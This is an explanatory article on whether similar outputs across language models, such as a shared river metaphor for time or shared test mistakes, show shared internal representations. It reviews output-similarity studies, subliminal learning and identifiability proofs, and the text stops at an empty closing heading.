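# Inferring internal representations in language models from regularities shared across outputs

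## What would it mean for models to share an internal representation?

A large language model is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, which its developers train on text to predict what comes next. Models from different companies often produce similar answers, make the same mistakes and favour the same phrases, and a single model will often give the same answer whether the question is in English, Japanese or Arabic. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside such networks, want to know when these regularities are evidence of a shared internal representation of the subject, either between two models or between two languages within one model. Outputs are easy to collect, and for many commercial models they are all an outsider can get, so people are often tempted to infer internal representations from them.

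In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each, with settings that allowed random variation. Most of the answers compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) ran a near-identical prompt on 15 more recent models and found the river in 80.5% of 750 responses, with the rest spread across rarer images such as sculptors, pickpockets and trains. They dispute that the answers form two clusters, but not that the river dominates. These results might suggest that the models hold the same concept of time, as something that flows, though neither paper draws that conclusion. Whether it is justified depends on what it means for models to hold the same concept internally, and on what else could have led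 them to give such similar answers.

### From text to a next-token distribution

Almost all current language models are transformers, which turn a prompt into an answer through broadly the same steps. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3, a model from 2020). Each layer has an attention block, which moves information from the vectors of earlier tokens into the vector of the current one, and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, which transforms each token's vector separately. Each block adds its result to the vector instead of overwriting it, so after the last layer the vector equals the starting vector plus everything the layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues,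 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream.

One step remains, and *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) gives it in a compact form. The model holds a matrix, the unembedding, with one column for every token in its vocabulary. Write x for the final vector at the last position and u_w for the column of token w. The dot product x · u_w is that token's score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

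P(next token is w) = exp(x · u_w) / Σ_v exp(x · u_v)

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The program draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and starts again. Whatever the model has computed about time reaches the reader only through these scores, and a great many different computations could put "river" at the top.

Elhage and colleagues analyze the extreme case of a transformer with no layers. It turns a token into a vector and that vector directly into scores for the next token, so at best it can reproduce how often each token follows each other token in the training text. That is enough to complete "Barack" with "Obama". Two such models trained on the same newspapers would always agree on "Obama", but their agreement would reflect word-pair frequencies, not knowledge of who Obama is. Full-sized models contain the same direct path in addition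 to their layers.

### Representations and features

A representation is a pattern of activity inside a model that carries information about something and that later computation can use. Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation (here, the pattern of numbers) from its content (what the pattern stands for), and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) argues that interpretability researchers should do the same. Two models that both compare time to a river could share the content "time flows" but carry it in quite different patterns.

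A feature is a smaller unit, a direction in the space of activations that corresponds to one concept or property. If φ is the direction for flowing water and h is the model's current activation, the dot product φ · h approximately measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding a multiple of φ to h should push the output towards rivers and currents. Researchers look for directions because individual neurons commonly respond to several unrelated things. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) regard the idea that concepts lie along directions as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list counterexamples. Their own definition is wider and includes any geometric structure in the activations that both predicts a concept and causally affects the associated behaviour.

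*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that "feature" may refer to a single neuron, a linear direction or a component of a circuit (a subnetwork whose parts jointly produce some behaviour). Two researchers who report "the same feature" in two models may therefore mean different kinds of object.

### Similar outputs and similar internals

In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde et al. (2023) distinguish functional similarity from representational similarity. Functional similarity is the degree to which two models give the same outputs for the same inputs, while representational similarity is the degree to which their internal activations for those inputs have the same structure under a stated measure.

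Outputs are easier to compare than activations because they have a fixed meaning. A probability of 0.6 for "river" means the same thing in both models, at least where the two cut text into the same tokens. But the seventh number in one model's activation vector has no counterpart in another model. Elhage and colleagues also point out that rotating a model's whole residual stream, and rotating every matrix that interacts with it to match, would change the activations but not the outputs. Anyone who compares activations must therefore decide in advance which differences to ignore, such as rotations or changes of scale, and the similarity score depends on that decision.

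If two models give different outputs, their activations must differ at some layer, unless the final step from vector to prediction explains the whole difference. But models with similar outputs may have dissimilar representations. Klabunde and colleagues also warn that two models may match on a test set because its items are easy, then diverge on unusual ones. The metaphor prompt may be one of these easy items. Of the twelve topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried, time produced the least varied answers when they compared each model's responses with one another.

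### Four claims that "common representation" can cover

People use the phrase "share an internal representation" for at least four claims, listed here from least to most demanding. A more demanding claim does not always imply the less demanding ones.

In the weakest sense, two models share a representation if the same information can be read out of both models' activations, for instance whether a text treats time as moving or as standing still. Researchers test this with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence that information can be present without being used. Models encode linguistic properties that their training task does not require. In the human visual system, experimenters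 can decode an object's category from many areas, but only some of those areas predict how the person will categorise it. Two models could therefore both encode that a text treats time as moving, without either using that information when it writes "river".

Shared geometry is a stronger requirement. To test for it, researchers can give two models the same list of words, such as dog, cat, wolf and jellyfish, and compare how the resulting vectors lie relative to each other in each model. For example, they can check whether "dog" is nearer to "cat" or to "wolf". If many such comparisons match, the two sets of vectors have the same shape, even if no vector in one model resembles any vector in the other. Ilia Sucholutsky, an AI researcher at New York University, described this to Quanta Magazine, in *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality*, as measuring "the similarity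 of similarities". Because the comparison covers a whole set of inputs, two models can match overall and still differ on the one concept at issue. They might arrange animals identically but arrange talk about time quite differently.

A claim of shared features is more specific. It says that a particular direction in one model has a counterpart in the other that responds to the same inputs. Researchers call this universality, which *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (2025) defines as the question of whether features and circuits from one model and task also exist in others. Both matches and failures to match can mislead. A match may be only partial, because one direction may not capture a whole concept. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal, where a single direction can steer a model towards or away from declining a request, but researchers may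 have missed other structures that also matter. A failure to match may come from the tools. Researchers often extract features with sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite activations as combinations of a few entries from a large dictionary. Hu and colleagues cite work in which separately trained autoencoders differed in their individual features but occupied reproducible subspaces.

The strongest claim is that the features play the same causal role. In both models, the "flowing" feature would have to become active for the same reasons, feed the same later steps and raise the probability of "river" by that route. Showing that "river" disappears when the feature is removed is not enough to establish this. Hu and colleagues give an example from zebra finches. Suddenly silencing a certain song region of the bird's brain stops singing at once, but after permanent damage to the region,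 the birds lose their song only temporarily. The sudden silencing disrupts circuits downstream, so its effect doesn't isolate what the region itself contributes. Similarly, when a component of a language model is deleted, later components can partly compensate for it. To establish a feature's role, a researcher has to specify in advance what operation it performs and which downstream quantities should and should not change when it changes.

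Even when representations play the same role, there is still some choice about what counts as the same. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which the algorithm behind a behaviour stayed fairly constant across training and model size while the components that carried it out changed. Whether this is the same mechanism depends on whether the components have to match or only the way the model arrives at its answer.

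### What a shared answer is evidence for

A common representation, in any of these senses, is one explanation for the repeated river metaphor. Another is a shared source, which could make the outputs match whether or not the internals do. "Time is a river" is an old figure of speech, and models trained on overlapping text will all have encountered it. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data pipelines and contamination from synthetic data (text that other models wrote) as possible reasons for the similarity they measured, but they leave the cause open. The prompt itself could also explain the match. Every model that adds two and two should get four, and a request for a metaphor about time, though formally open, may have only a few answers that come readily. It is hard to say how few, because neither study included a comparable group of people given the same request. If 80% of human writers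 also chose the river, the models' agreement would look much less remarkable.

These explanations are compatible. Overlapping training text may well be why two models develop similar internals. But if that text would have led both models to the same answer even with dissimilar internals, we cannot tell from the answer whether their internals are similar.

Bayes' rule makes this precise. Let S stand for "the two models share the representation" and E for "they give the same answer". Then

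odds of S after seeing E = odds of S before × P(E if S) / P(E if not S)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much the evidence should change the odds that the models share a representation. As a hypothetical example, suppose the odds start even, and two models would both write "river" with probability 0.9 if they shared a representation and 0.8 if they did not. If both write it, the ratio is 1.125, and the probability of a shared representation rises from 50% to 53%. Now suppose the two models instead make the same unusual mistake, which has probability 0.9 with a shared representation and 0.1 without one. The ratio is 9, and the probability rises from 50% to 90%. If the starting probability were 10%, the same mistake would raise it to 50%.

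So strange agreements count for more than expected ones, but the 0.1 in that example needs defending. Two models with dissimilar internals could both reproduce an odd error if it appears on a widely copied web page, just as a teacher who finds the same peculiar error in two exam scripts suspects copying before concluding that the students think alike. If this possibility raises the second probability from 0.1 to 0.7, the error increases the probability of a shared representation from 50% to only 56%. An odd error is good evidence against coincidence and against a narrow prompt, but poor evidence against a common source until someone has checked the training data.

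The same concern applies when many models agree. Suppose the hypothesis is that all 25 models share the representation, and 24 of them repeat the first one's river. If the matches were independent under each hypothesis, each would contribute a ratio of 1.125, and the combined ratio would be about 17, which would raise even odds to 94%. But matches between models with common training data are not independent. If the models all learned the phrase from the same pages, then once one of them produces it, the other matches are to be expected. In the extreme case, 24 matches provide no more evidence than one, and the probability is back at 53%. Quanta Magazine reports a parallel argument about internal similarity: models trained on the same data may only be picking up that dataset's quirks, so agreement between models trained on different data is stronger evidence, and agreement between a language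 model and a vision model is stronger still.

The likelihood ratio also depends on which of the four claims S stands for. Suppose S is the claim that the same features play the same causal role in both models. "Not S" then includes every pair of models that shares the information, the geometry and even the features but uses them differently, and many of those pairs would also write "river". A stricter S leaves more cases in which S is false and the answers still match. A shared answer therefore tends to be the weakest evidence for the conclusion people most often want to draw from it, that the models reach the answer in the same way.

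## How alike are the outputs of different models, and what explains it?

The more often two models would agree anyway, the less a shared answer reveals about their internals. Researchers have measured agreement mainly by scoring how similar models' free-form answers are in meaning, or by counting how often models make the same mistake on questions with a known answer.

### Similarity scores for open-ended answers

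The river metaphors in *Artificial Hivemind* came from a larger experiment. Jiang and colleagues collected questions that real users had put to a chatbot and kept about 26,000 that allow many good answers, such as requests for a motto or a product description. They gave 100 of these prompts to each model 50 times. A separate OpenAI model then turned every answer into a vector, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The similarity of two answers is the cosine of the angle between their vectors a and b:

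cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

A score of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and unrelated texts score near 0. The vectors represent the finished text, not the activations of the model that wrote it, so the scores measure only functional similarity.

For pairs of different models, the average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and a version of Alibaba's Qwen, both Chinese models, scored 0.82, and DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.81. Some answers shared exact phrases. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a collection of slim phone cases.

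Jiang and colleagues compared these scores with those for answers to different prompts, which fell between 0.1 and 0.2. Against that baseline 0.8 looks very high, partly because two answers to the same prompt share a subject, a format and much of their vocabulary, whether or not they express the same idea. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked for a stricter null baseline, the score when the relationship of interest is absent. Using answers from 43 of the original study's models, they compared pairs that responded to the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity was 0.72 when they identified different ideas by clustering the vectors and pairing answers from different clusters, and 0.70 when they had a language model read each answer and label its main idea.

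Of these different-idea pairs, 32% under the clustering method and 20% under the labelling method also passed 0.8, the original study's main threshold. A score of 0.8 may therefore mean only that two models wrote about the same subject in the same format. Subject and format don't explain every high score, since 61% of the original study's same-prompt pairs passed 0.8, two to three times the rate for different ideas. But those pairs were repeated answers by a single model. The averages for different models start at 0.71, almost exactly the median for different-idea pairs. The two figures cover somewhat different sets of prompts, but they suggest that answers from the least similar models may be no closer than two answers with different ideas. The most similar models do seem to have more in common than the prompt.

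The claim that metaphors about time form two clusters, a river and a weaver, has a different weakness. Jiang and colleagues saw the clusters in a scatter plot that reduced each long vector to two numbers. When Schaeffer and colleagues made the same kind of plot from their own data, it kept only 25–41% of the variation among the answers. Clustering methods that used far more of each vector found more than two groups at almost every setting. Direct labelling of the text in the original study's data found a river in 90.2% of 2,150 answers and any kind of weaving in only 3.3%. The newer models' figure of 80.5% for the river includes replies that offered several metaphors. Among answers that gave a single metaphor, it was 85.1%.

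The models can produce other metaphors, though. Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the request, for example by telling the model it was a poet known for startling images. Across twelve topics, the most effective wordings reduced the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers from 48% to about 34%, although many more answers became impossible to classify. Two models with the same most common metaphor could therefore still differ in how they rank the others, and a single sampled answer from each would rarely reveal the difference.

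### How much do people agree?

These scores would be easier to interpret next to human ones. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a few human answers online but left them out because they suspected that language models had written most of them. In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) used an existing collection of conversations written by volunteers. They chose 30 prompts in each of 13 languages, all with at least three human replies, and ran each prompt 50 times on each of 23 open-weight models.

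Answers from two different models had an average similarity of 0.750, compared with 0.657 for answers from two different people. Of the 253 pairs of models, 245 scored above the human average. The other eight pairs all included one of the two smallest models, which often wrote incoherent text in languages other than English.

In Basque, the pattern was reversed, and people's answers were more alike than the models'. Basque is also one of the three languages these models translate into worst. In general, the better a model translated into a language, the more uniform its answers in that language were compared with people's. That analysis used repeated answers from one model, but different models may also agree less in languages they handle poorly, because they make mistakes instead of finding the expected answer. If so, the low agreement in Basque could be due more to broken sentences than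 to differences in the models' concepts.

The gap between 0.750 and 0.657 probably has several causes. The human figure rests on only about three replies per prompt. The models' answers were also longer, averaging 2,337 characters against 585, and two long answers are likely to share more points than two short ones. When Davey and colleagues cut answers to 500 characters to test for this, the gap barely changed, but they tested only repeated answers from a single model, not pairs of different models. For five of the Qwen models, the text they compared also included the working notes the model writes before its answer.

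The human average is even lower than the 0.70–0.72 that Schaeffer and colleagues found for model answers with different ideas. The prompts differed, so the two results aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that part of the gap between models and people comes from the models' similar style and length rather than from shared ideas.

Each language in the study had its own prompts, so the results show how alike different models' outputs are within a language, but not whether one model gives the same answer in two languages.

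### Shared mistakes

Two models may both give the right answer simply because both are accurate. If each gets 90% of a test right and their successes are independent, both will be right on 81% of the questions. There are usually several ways to be wrong, so two models are less likely to make the same mistake by chance. By the likelihood-ratio argument above, a shared mistake is therefore stronger evidence of some connection between them.

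In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) calculated how often each pair of models picked the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. They used existing results from two public leaderboards, one run by the AI company Hugging Face and the other, Helm, by Stanford University.

| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
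| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer, average over pairs | 42.3% | 60% |
| Expected if models picked wrong options at random | 12.7% | 33.3% |

Every pair on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than random choice would predict. But random choice is a weak baseline, for much the same reason that answers to different prompts were. Test writers make some wrong options more tempting than others. Suppose that on each Helm question one wrong option attracts 70% of all wrong answers, and the other two attract 20% and 10%. Two models that err independently would then choose the same one with probability 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54, not far below the observed 0.60. To know how much agreement the questions themselves produce, we would need to know how often people who get them wrong choose the same option.

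This objection applies less to comparisons between pairs of models, because every pair answered the same questions. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, models from the same developer agreed on their mistakes 6.6 percentage points more often than other pairs, and models with the same base architecture 7.6 points more often, with the other factors held constant. Models of similar size also agreed more. But two models of average accuracy that shared neither developer nor architecture still agreed about 40% of the time, so most of the agreement doesn't depend on either.

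Agreement also rose with accuracy. By Kim and colleagues' coefficients, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average would agree on their mistakes about 13.5 points more often on Helm and 5 points more often on the Hugging Face leaderboard. This could mean that better models grow more alike internally, and Kim and colleagues point to research on similar representations across models as a possible mechanism. But accurate models get the easy questions right, so their remaining mistakes may be mostly on questions with a very tempting wrong option. Mistakes in the answer key would also raise agreement, because two models that both gave the true answer would count as making the same error.

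Some pairs agreed so closely that tempting options can't be the whole explanation. When two of Meta's Llama models, one apparently built from the other, were both wrong, they chose the same option 97% of the time. For Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra, a model from the company Writer, the figure was 99.87%. Both were wrong on about 3,100 of the Helm questions (22%), and they chose different options on only about four of those. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between the two. Agreement this close suggests a common origin, or perhaps an error in the recorded data, but we can't tell which from the agreement alone.

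Models also make similar errors in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. A model's error on each question was p − o, where p is the predicted probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The errors correlated at 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82 for the three pairs of models. For comparison, Spiro cites earlier work that found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

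The correlations look impressive, but much of their size could come from the way he defines an error. Both models' errors subtract the same outcome, and this alone makes them move together. Imagine two forecasters who pick probabilities at random, independently of each other and of the events. The correlation between their errors would be

r = Var(o) / (Var(o) + Var(p))

where Var(o) is the variance of the outcomes and Var(p) the variance of each forecaster's predictions. If half the events happen, Var(o) is 0.25. If the predictions have a standard deviation of 0.25, Var(p) is 0.0625, and r is 0.80. Two forecasters with nothing in common would thus score about as high as GPT-4o and Claude. Real models' predictions do track the outcomes to some extent, so the formula doesn't apply to them exactly. A better test would compare the models' predictions separately for events that happened and events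 that did not. The comparison with people is also hard to interpret unless the earlier studies defined errors in the same way.

All three models tended to overestimate the chance that an event would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Spiro suggests three possible reasons for their similarity: overlapping training data, similar training from human feedback, and a common transformer architecture. His study can't separate their effects.

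### Overlapping text and similar post-training

The most obvious reason different models produce similar outputs is that many developers train them on the same large collections of web pages, such as the public archive Common Crawl. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), a paper on models' legal judgments, cites work by Vu, Reeves and Wenger on this overlap and adds similar training objectives and similar post-training as other likely causes. The paper doesn't test these explanations.

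Post-training turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant. It often begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from examples of instructions and good answers. Developers then train the model further on people's or other models' preferences between answers, and sometimes reward it for correct solutions. Many researchers have blamed these later stages for making models repetitive. If that were right, similar post-training at different companies might lead quite different base models to produce similar outputs.

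Fortier, Chen and West (2026) tested this in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* with four models whose developers had released versions from each stage. They gave each version the 100 prompts from *Artificial Hivemind*. After supervised fine-tuning, a model's repeated answers to most prompts already had an average similarity above 0.7, and the later stages raised it only modestly. A similarity of 0.7 is weak evidence on its own that the ideas were the same, given the stricter baseline of Schaeffer and colleagues. But the prompts that drew the most uniform answers after supervised fine-tuning were largely the same ones that did so after the final stage, so the later stages did not create the pattern.

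Fortier and colleagues then tested whether fine-tuning itself creates the favourite metaphors. They fine-tuned a base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on 950 general examples plus 30 metaphors, none of which covered the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or used the comparisons under study. The model still had a clear favourite for every topic except hope. They repeated the training with one extra example per topic, which in one version was deliberately odd. When the extra example compared time to a sandwich, the model did not adopt that comparison and still used the river in 48% of its answers. They had to include the odd example five to seven times before the model adopted it. A single example of the model's existing favourite, however, raised that favourite's share to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic.

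The most common metaphors also appeared in base models, before any fine-tuning. When Fortier and colleagues asked for a metaphor for time with a plain prompt, the Llama base model gave varied answers, including a rubber band and a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front, as an assistant might, it compared time to a river in 87% of answers. Under the same prompt, the base models OLMo 3 and Qwen3 most often called time a thief, in 85% and 76% of answers respectively. All three models most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge, but each had a different most common metaphor for nostalgia.

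This suggests that the models learn several standard comparisons from their original training text, and that later training or the wording of the prompt leads them to favor one. Similar post-training at different companies might lead models to favor the same one, which would help explain why finished models agree on the river more than these base models did. Fortier and colleagues did not test that, and they ran the fine-tuning experiments on only one base model. In a preliminary analysis, they also found that how often a comparison occurs in the training text does not by itself predict which metaphors a model converges on. This complicates the idea that models merely repeat the most common phrase, but they did not study the training text in detail, so it remains unclear what else is involved.

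None of this settles whether the internals match. A later section takes up how much overlapping data affects the representations themselves.

### Learning from other models

Models can also become similar by learning from each other's text. Developers often train one model on another's answers, and text written by chatbots ends up on the web, where later models learn from it. A phrase such as "Elevate your iPhone" could spread from one company's model to another's even if the two models represent phones differently.

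How much a model learns from another's text seems to depend on how closely the two are related. *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026) trained a small Qwen2.5 model on text from four sources and measured how much its test scores improved. Its own text helped most, followed by text from a larger model of the same lineage, and text from a different family helped least. Text from Qwen3-8B, a stronger model from the same company but with different training, helped less than text from the weaker Qwen2.5-7B. These scores don't show whether the small model also picked up the tendencies of the models that wrote its training text.

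Habits can also pass between models through training data that never mentions them. Cloud and colleagues, in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), told a teacher model that it loved cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed any output that contained anything other than numbers and trained a student model on the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, its answer was often cats. The effect appeared mainly when teacher and student had started from the same weights.

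One proposed explanation, by Zur and colleagues, is that tokens are entangled. A model scores every possible next token with the same final vector (see the formula in the previous section), so changing the vector to favour one token also changes the scores of others. A teacher that favours "cat" may therefore also slightly favour certain numbers. A student that learns to favour those numbers will also raise its score for "cat", provided that its own weights link the same tokens. A student with different weights would have different links, so learning the same numbers would not make it favour "cat".

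The effect is fragile even between matching models. Researchers had found it in open-weight models using LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the transfer was strongest when this added set was of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the model's weights instead. It also depended on the prompt. In one case, a Qwen student trained on numbers from a teacher that favored wolves mentioned wolves in about 50% of its answers when the prompt included the opening instructions used in training, but in only 13% without them. Without the training, the figure was 9%.

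Subliminal learning is an unlikely reason for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 to write similar advertisements, because it requires models that are already alike inside, and their developers trained these two separately. But it is an exception to the usual worry that a common source can explain similar outputs without similar internals. In subliminal learning, the common source is a list of numbers, which produces a shared preference for cats only because the two models were already alike inside. Someone who saw only the shared preference could not distinguish this case from two unrelated models that were both trained on a lot of text about cats.

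### Telling models apart

Despite this agreement, models remain easy to recognise. For *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers gave many models the same prompts and trained a classifier to identify which model had written each answer. The classifier was highly accurate across a wide range of model combinations. For post-trained models, even the first few tokens of an answer carried some information about which model had written it.

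The similarity studies also contain evidence of these differences. On all 390 of their prompts, Davey and colleagues found that two answers from the same model were more alike than two from different models, with average similarities of 0.857 within a model and 0.750 between models. For each prompt, Jiang and colleagues pooled 1,250 answers from 25 models and picked out the 50 most similar, which came from about eight different models on average. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that this number would be about 22 if the models were indistinguishable and one if each model's answers formed a separate group.

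A classifier can tell models apart by any stable difference, however small, such as a habit of starting with "Certainly" or putting words in bold. A similarity score mostly reflects the subject and main idea of the whole answer, so two models can score high on similarity and still be easy to tell apart. They might produce the river metaphor through the same internal process and differ only in how they introduce it. A recognisable style is therefore no better evidence that two models have different representations than a shared metaphor is that they have the same ones.

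## Does identical output behaviour imply identical representations?

Two models that share a metaphor or a wrong answer agree on a tiny part of what anyone could ask them. Even if both models gave the same probability to every possible next token after every possible text, only their final vectors would have to correspond, and only up to a certain kind of transformation. Their earlier layers could still differ. If the probabilities are extremely close but not identical, even the final vectors may have little in common.

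### When every probability matches

The main result concerns the softmax formula from the first section. With f(x) for the final vector after a context x, and g(y) for token y's column of the unembedding matrix, it reads

P(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ_v exp(f(x) · g(v))

Researchers in this area call f(x) the embedding of the context and g(y) the unembedding of the token. Both are lists of M numbers, where M is the model's width. The formula doesn't restrict how the model computes f(x), so it covers transformers of any depth and many image classifiers.

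Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, asked how far the probabilities determine these vectors, a property known as identifiability. Their proof is short. Take two models with the same width and vocabulary, and mark the second model's vectors with a prime. If the models give the same probabilities, they also give the same ratio between the probabilities of any two tokens a and b. The sum in the denominator cancels out of that ratio, and taking logarithms leaves

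f(x) · (g(a) − g(b)) = f′(x) · (g′(a) − g′(b))

Every pair of tokens supplies one such equation. M pairs supply M equations, which is enough to solve for the M numbers in f(x) as long as none of the equations is redundant. Put the M differences g(a) − g(b) side by side as the columns of a matrix L, and build L′ from the second model in the same way. Then

Lᵀ f(x) = L′ᵀ f′(x), so f(x) = A f′(x) with A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹ L′ᵀ

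Because A does not depend on the context x, the same linear transformation converts the second model's final vector into the first model's for every context. A is invertible, so the conversion also works in reverse. A similar argument relates the two models' unembeddings through the inverse of Aᵀ, apart from a constant vector that a model can add to all its unembeddings without changing any probability.

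The diversity condition is the requirement that no equation be redundant. The differences between unembeddings must span the whole M-dimensional space, and *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) also requires the embeddings to span it. For example, if a model of width two has all its unembeddings on the horizontal axis, the vertical part of f(x) never affects a score. Two such models could therefore have entirely different vertical parts and still agree on every probability. The condition requires at least M + 1 tokens, which language models easily have. The smallest GPT-2 has a width of 768 and a vocabulary of about 50,000.

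### What a linear transformation leaves intact

Two models can produce identical outputs from different representations. Suppose a model of width two has the embedding f = (1, 2) for some context and the unembedding g = (3, 1) for some token. The token's score is 1×3 + 2×1 = 5. We can build a second model by doubling the first number of every embedding and halving the second (the transformation A = diag(2, ½)), then doing the reverse to every unembedding. The embedding becomes (2, 1), the unembedding becomes (1.5, 2), and the score is still 2×1.5 + 1×2 = 5. The two models' scores match for every context and token, so no experiment on outputs could distinguish them.

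But the contexts now have different positions relative to each other. Suppose a second context has the embedding (2, 1) in the first model, where its cosine similarity with (1, 2) is 0.80. In the second model, the first context is at (2, 1) and the second is at (4, 0.5), so their similarity is 0.94. A different A would send them to (1, 0) and (0, 1), where their similarity is zero. Which contexts count as near neighbours can therefore change while the outputs stay the same.

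Linear relationships are preserved, so if the difference between two contexts' representations equals the difference between another two in one model, the corresponding differences are also equal in the other. A linear probe with weights w scores a context by w · f(x), and a probe on the second model with suitably transformed weights gives every context exactly the same score.

Perfect agreement thus supports the weakest of the four claims in the first section, at least for information that a linear probe can read from the final vector. It also means that every direction in one model's final layer has a counterpart in the other's, with the same effect on the next token. It does not support the claim of shared geometry, in the sense of distances and angles, because two final layers can correspond direction by direction even if "dog" is nearer to "cat" in one model and nearer to "wolf" in the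 other.

Real models never agree perfectly, so Roeder and colleagues checked whether trained models come close to the predicted linear relationship. They used canonical correlation, a method that finds the linear transformations under which two sets of vectors agree best. The average score is 1 if a linear transformation fits perfectly and 0 if there is no linear relationship. In a small simulated task with 18 classes, two separately trained networks scored 1, apart from estimation error. In a comparison of four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences, the last layers were much more strongly correlated between models than three earlier layers were.

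This fits the theorem, although the theorem does not strictly apply because the four models have different widths and do not give equal probabilities. Even without a proof, we might have expected the models to agree best at the last layer, since it is closest to the output and all four models learned to predict the same kind of text.

### When the probabilities nearly match

The usual measure of how far one distribution q is from another distribution p is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

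KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_y p(y) log(p(y) / q(y))

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero only if they are identical. To compare two models, researchers average it over many contexts. Ordinary training on text sampled from a distribution p also reduces, on average, the model's KL divergence from p.

The divergence weights each token's contribution by p(y), so disagreements about improbable tokens hardly affect it. Suppose that, after some prompt, one model gives "river" a probability of 0.99, "thief" 0.009 and "sandwich" 0.001, while another swaps the last two probabilities. The divergence is about 0.018. If the two improbable tokens were a hundred times rarer in both models, the divergence would drop to about 0.00018, but the models would still disagree by a factor of nine about each of them. The proof above used the ratios between all tokens, common and rare, and the two models' ratios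 would be no closer than before.

Nielsen and colleagues proved that for any tolerance, however small, there are two models whose KL divergence is below it and whose embeddings are far from any linear relationship. Their construction can be illustrated in two dimensions with six unembeddings of equal length, arranged like clock hands pointing to 12, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. "River" is at 12, "thief" at 2 and "sandwich" at 6. Contexts where a word is likely to come next have embeddings that lie along that word's hand.

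In the second model, the hands of "thief" and "sandwich" are swapped, and their contexts move with them. Every context keeps its length and its angle to its own word's hand, so both models always rank the same word first. Their lower rankings differ. After a context where "river" comes top, the first model ranks "thief" well above "sandwich", and the second does the opposite. No linear transformation maps one arrangement to the other, because one that leaves the contexts at 12 and 4 in place must leave the entire plane in place, but the contexts at 2 and 6 have moved.

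The two models still have clearly different probabilities, so the last step is to lengthen all the hands. If each has length ρ and the "river" context has length 1, "river" scores ρ and its nearest rival, 60 degrees away, scores ρ/2. The rival's probability is then e^(−ρ/2) times that of "river", or 22% of it at ρ = 3 and 0.01% at ρ = 18. The logarithms of the ratios that differ between the models grow only in proportion to ρ, while their weights in the KL divergence shrink exponentially, so the divergence goes to zero without any change to the embeddings.

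In a simulation they constructed, Nielsen and colleagues measured a KL divergence of 0.89 at ρ = 3 and 0.0001 at ρ = 18. The mean canonical correlation between the embeddings never rose above 0.001.

A corollary applies the same idea to training. Researchers usually fit models to data rather than to each other, and judge each model by its cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p for the correct answer. If every input in the dataset has a single correct label, two models can both get arbitrarily close to zero loss while their embeddings remain far from linearly related. The single-label assumption fits language less well than image labels, because many words can follow "time is a", and a model has to spread its probability over them to do well. But in many other contexts only a few tokens are plausible, and the tens of thousands of others get almost no probability.

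The theorem shows that such pairs exist, but not that training produces them. Nielsen and colleagues looked for an example among image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. They restricted the final vectors to two dimensions so they could plot them. The truck cluster lay between automobiles and ships in one training run, and between automobiles and horses in another. The two networks had almost equal test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, but a mean canonical correlation of only 0.55.

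The rearranged clusters look like the construction, but this pair illustrates equal performance better than nearly equal outputs, because the KL divergence between the networks was about 1.1. A network that was certain of every answer would have a divergence of only 2.3 from uniform guessing among ten classes. Two dimensions also leave very little room for ten classes, and a language model has hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

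### Distances that do limit the difference

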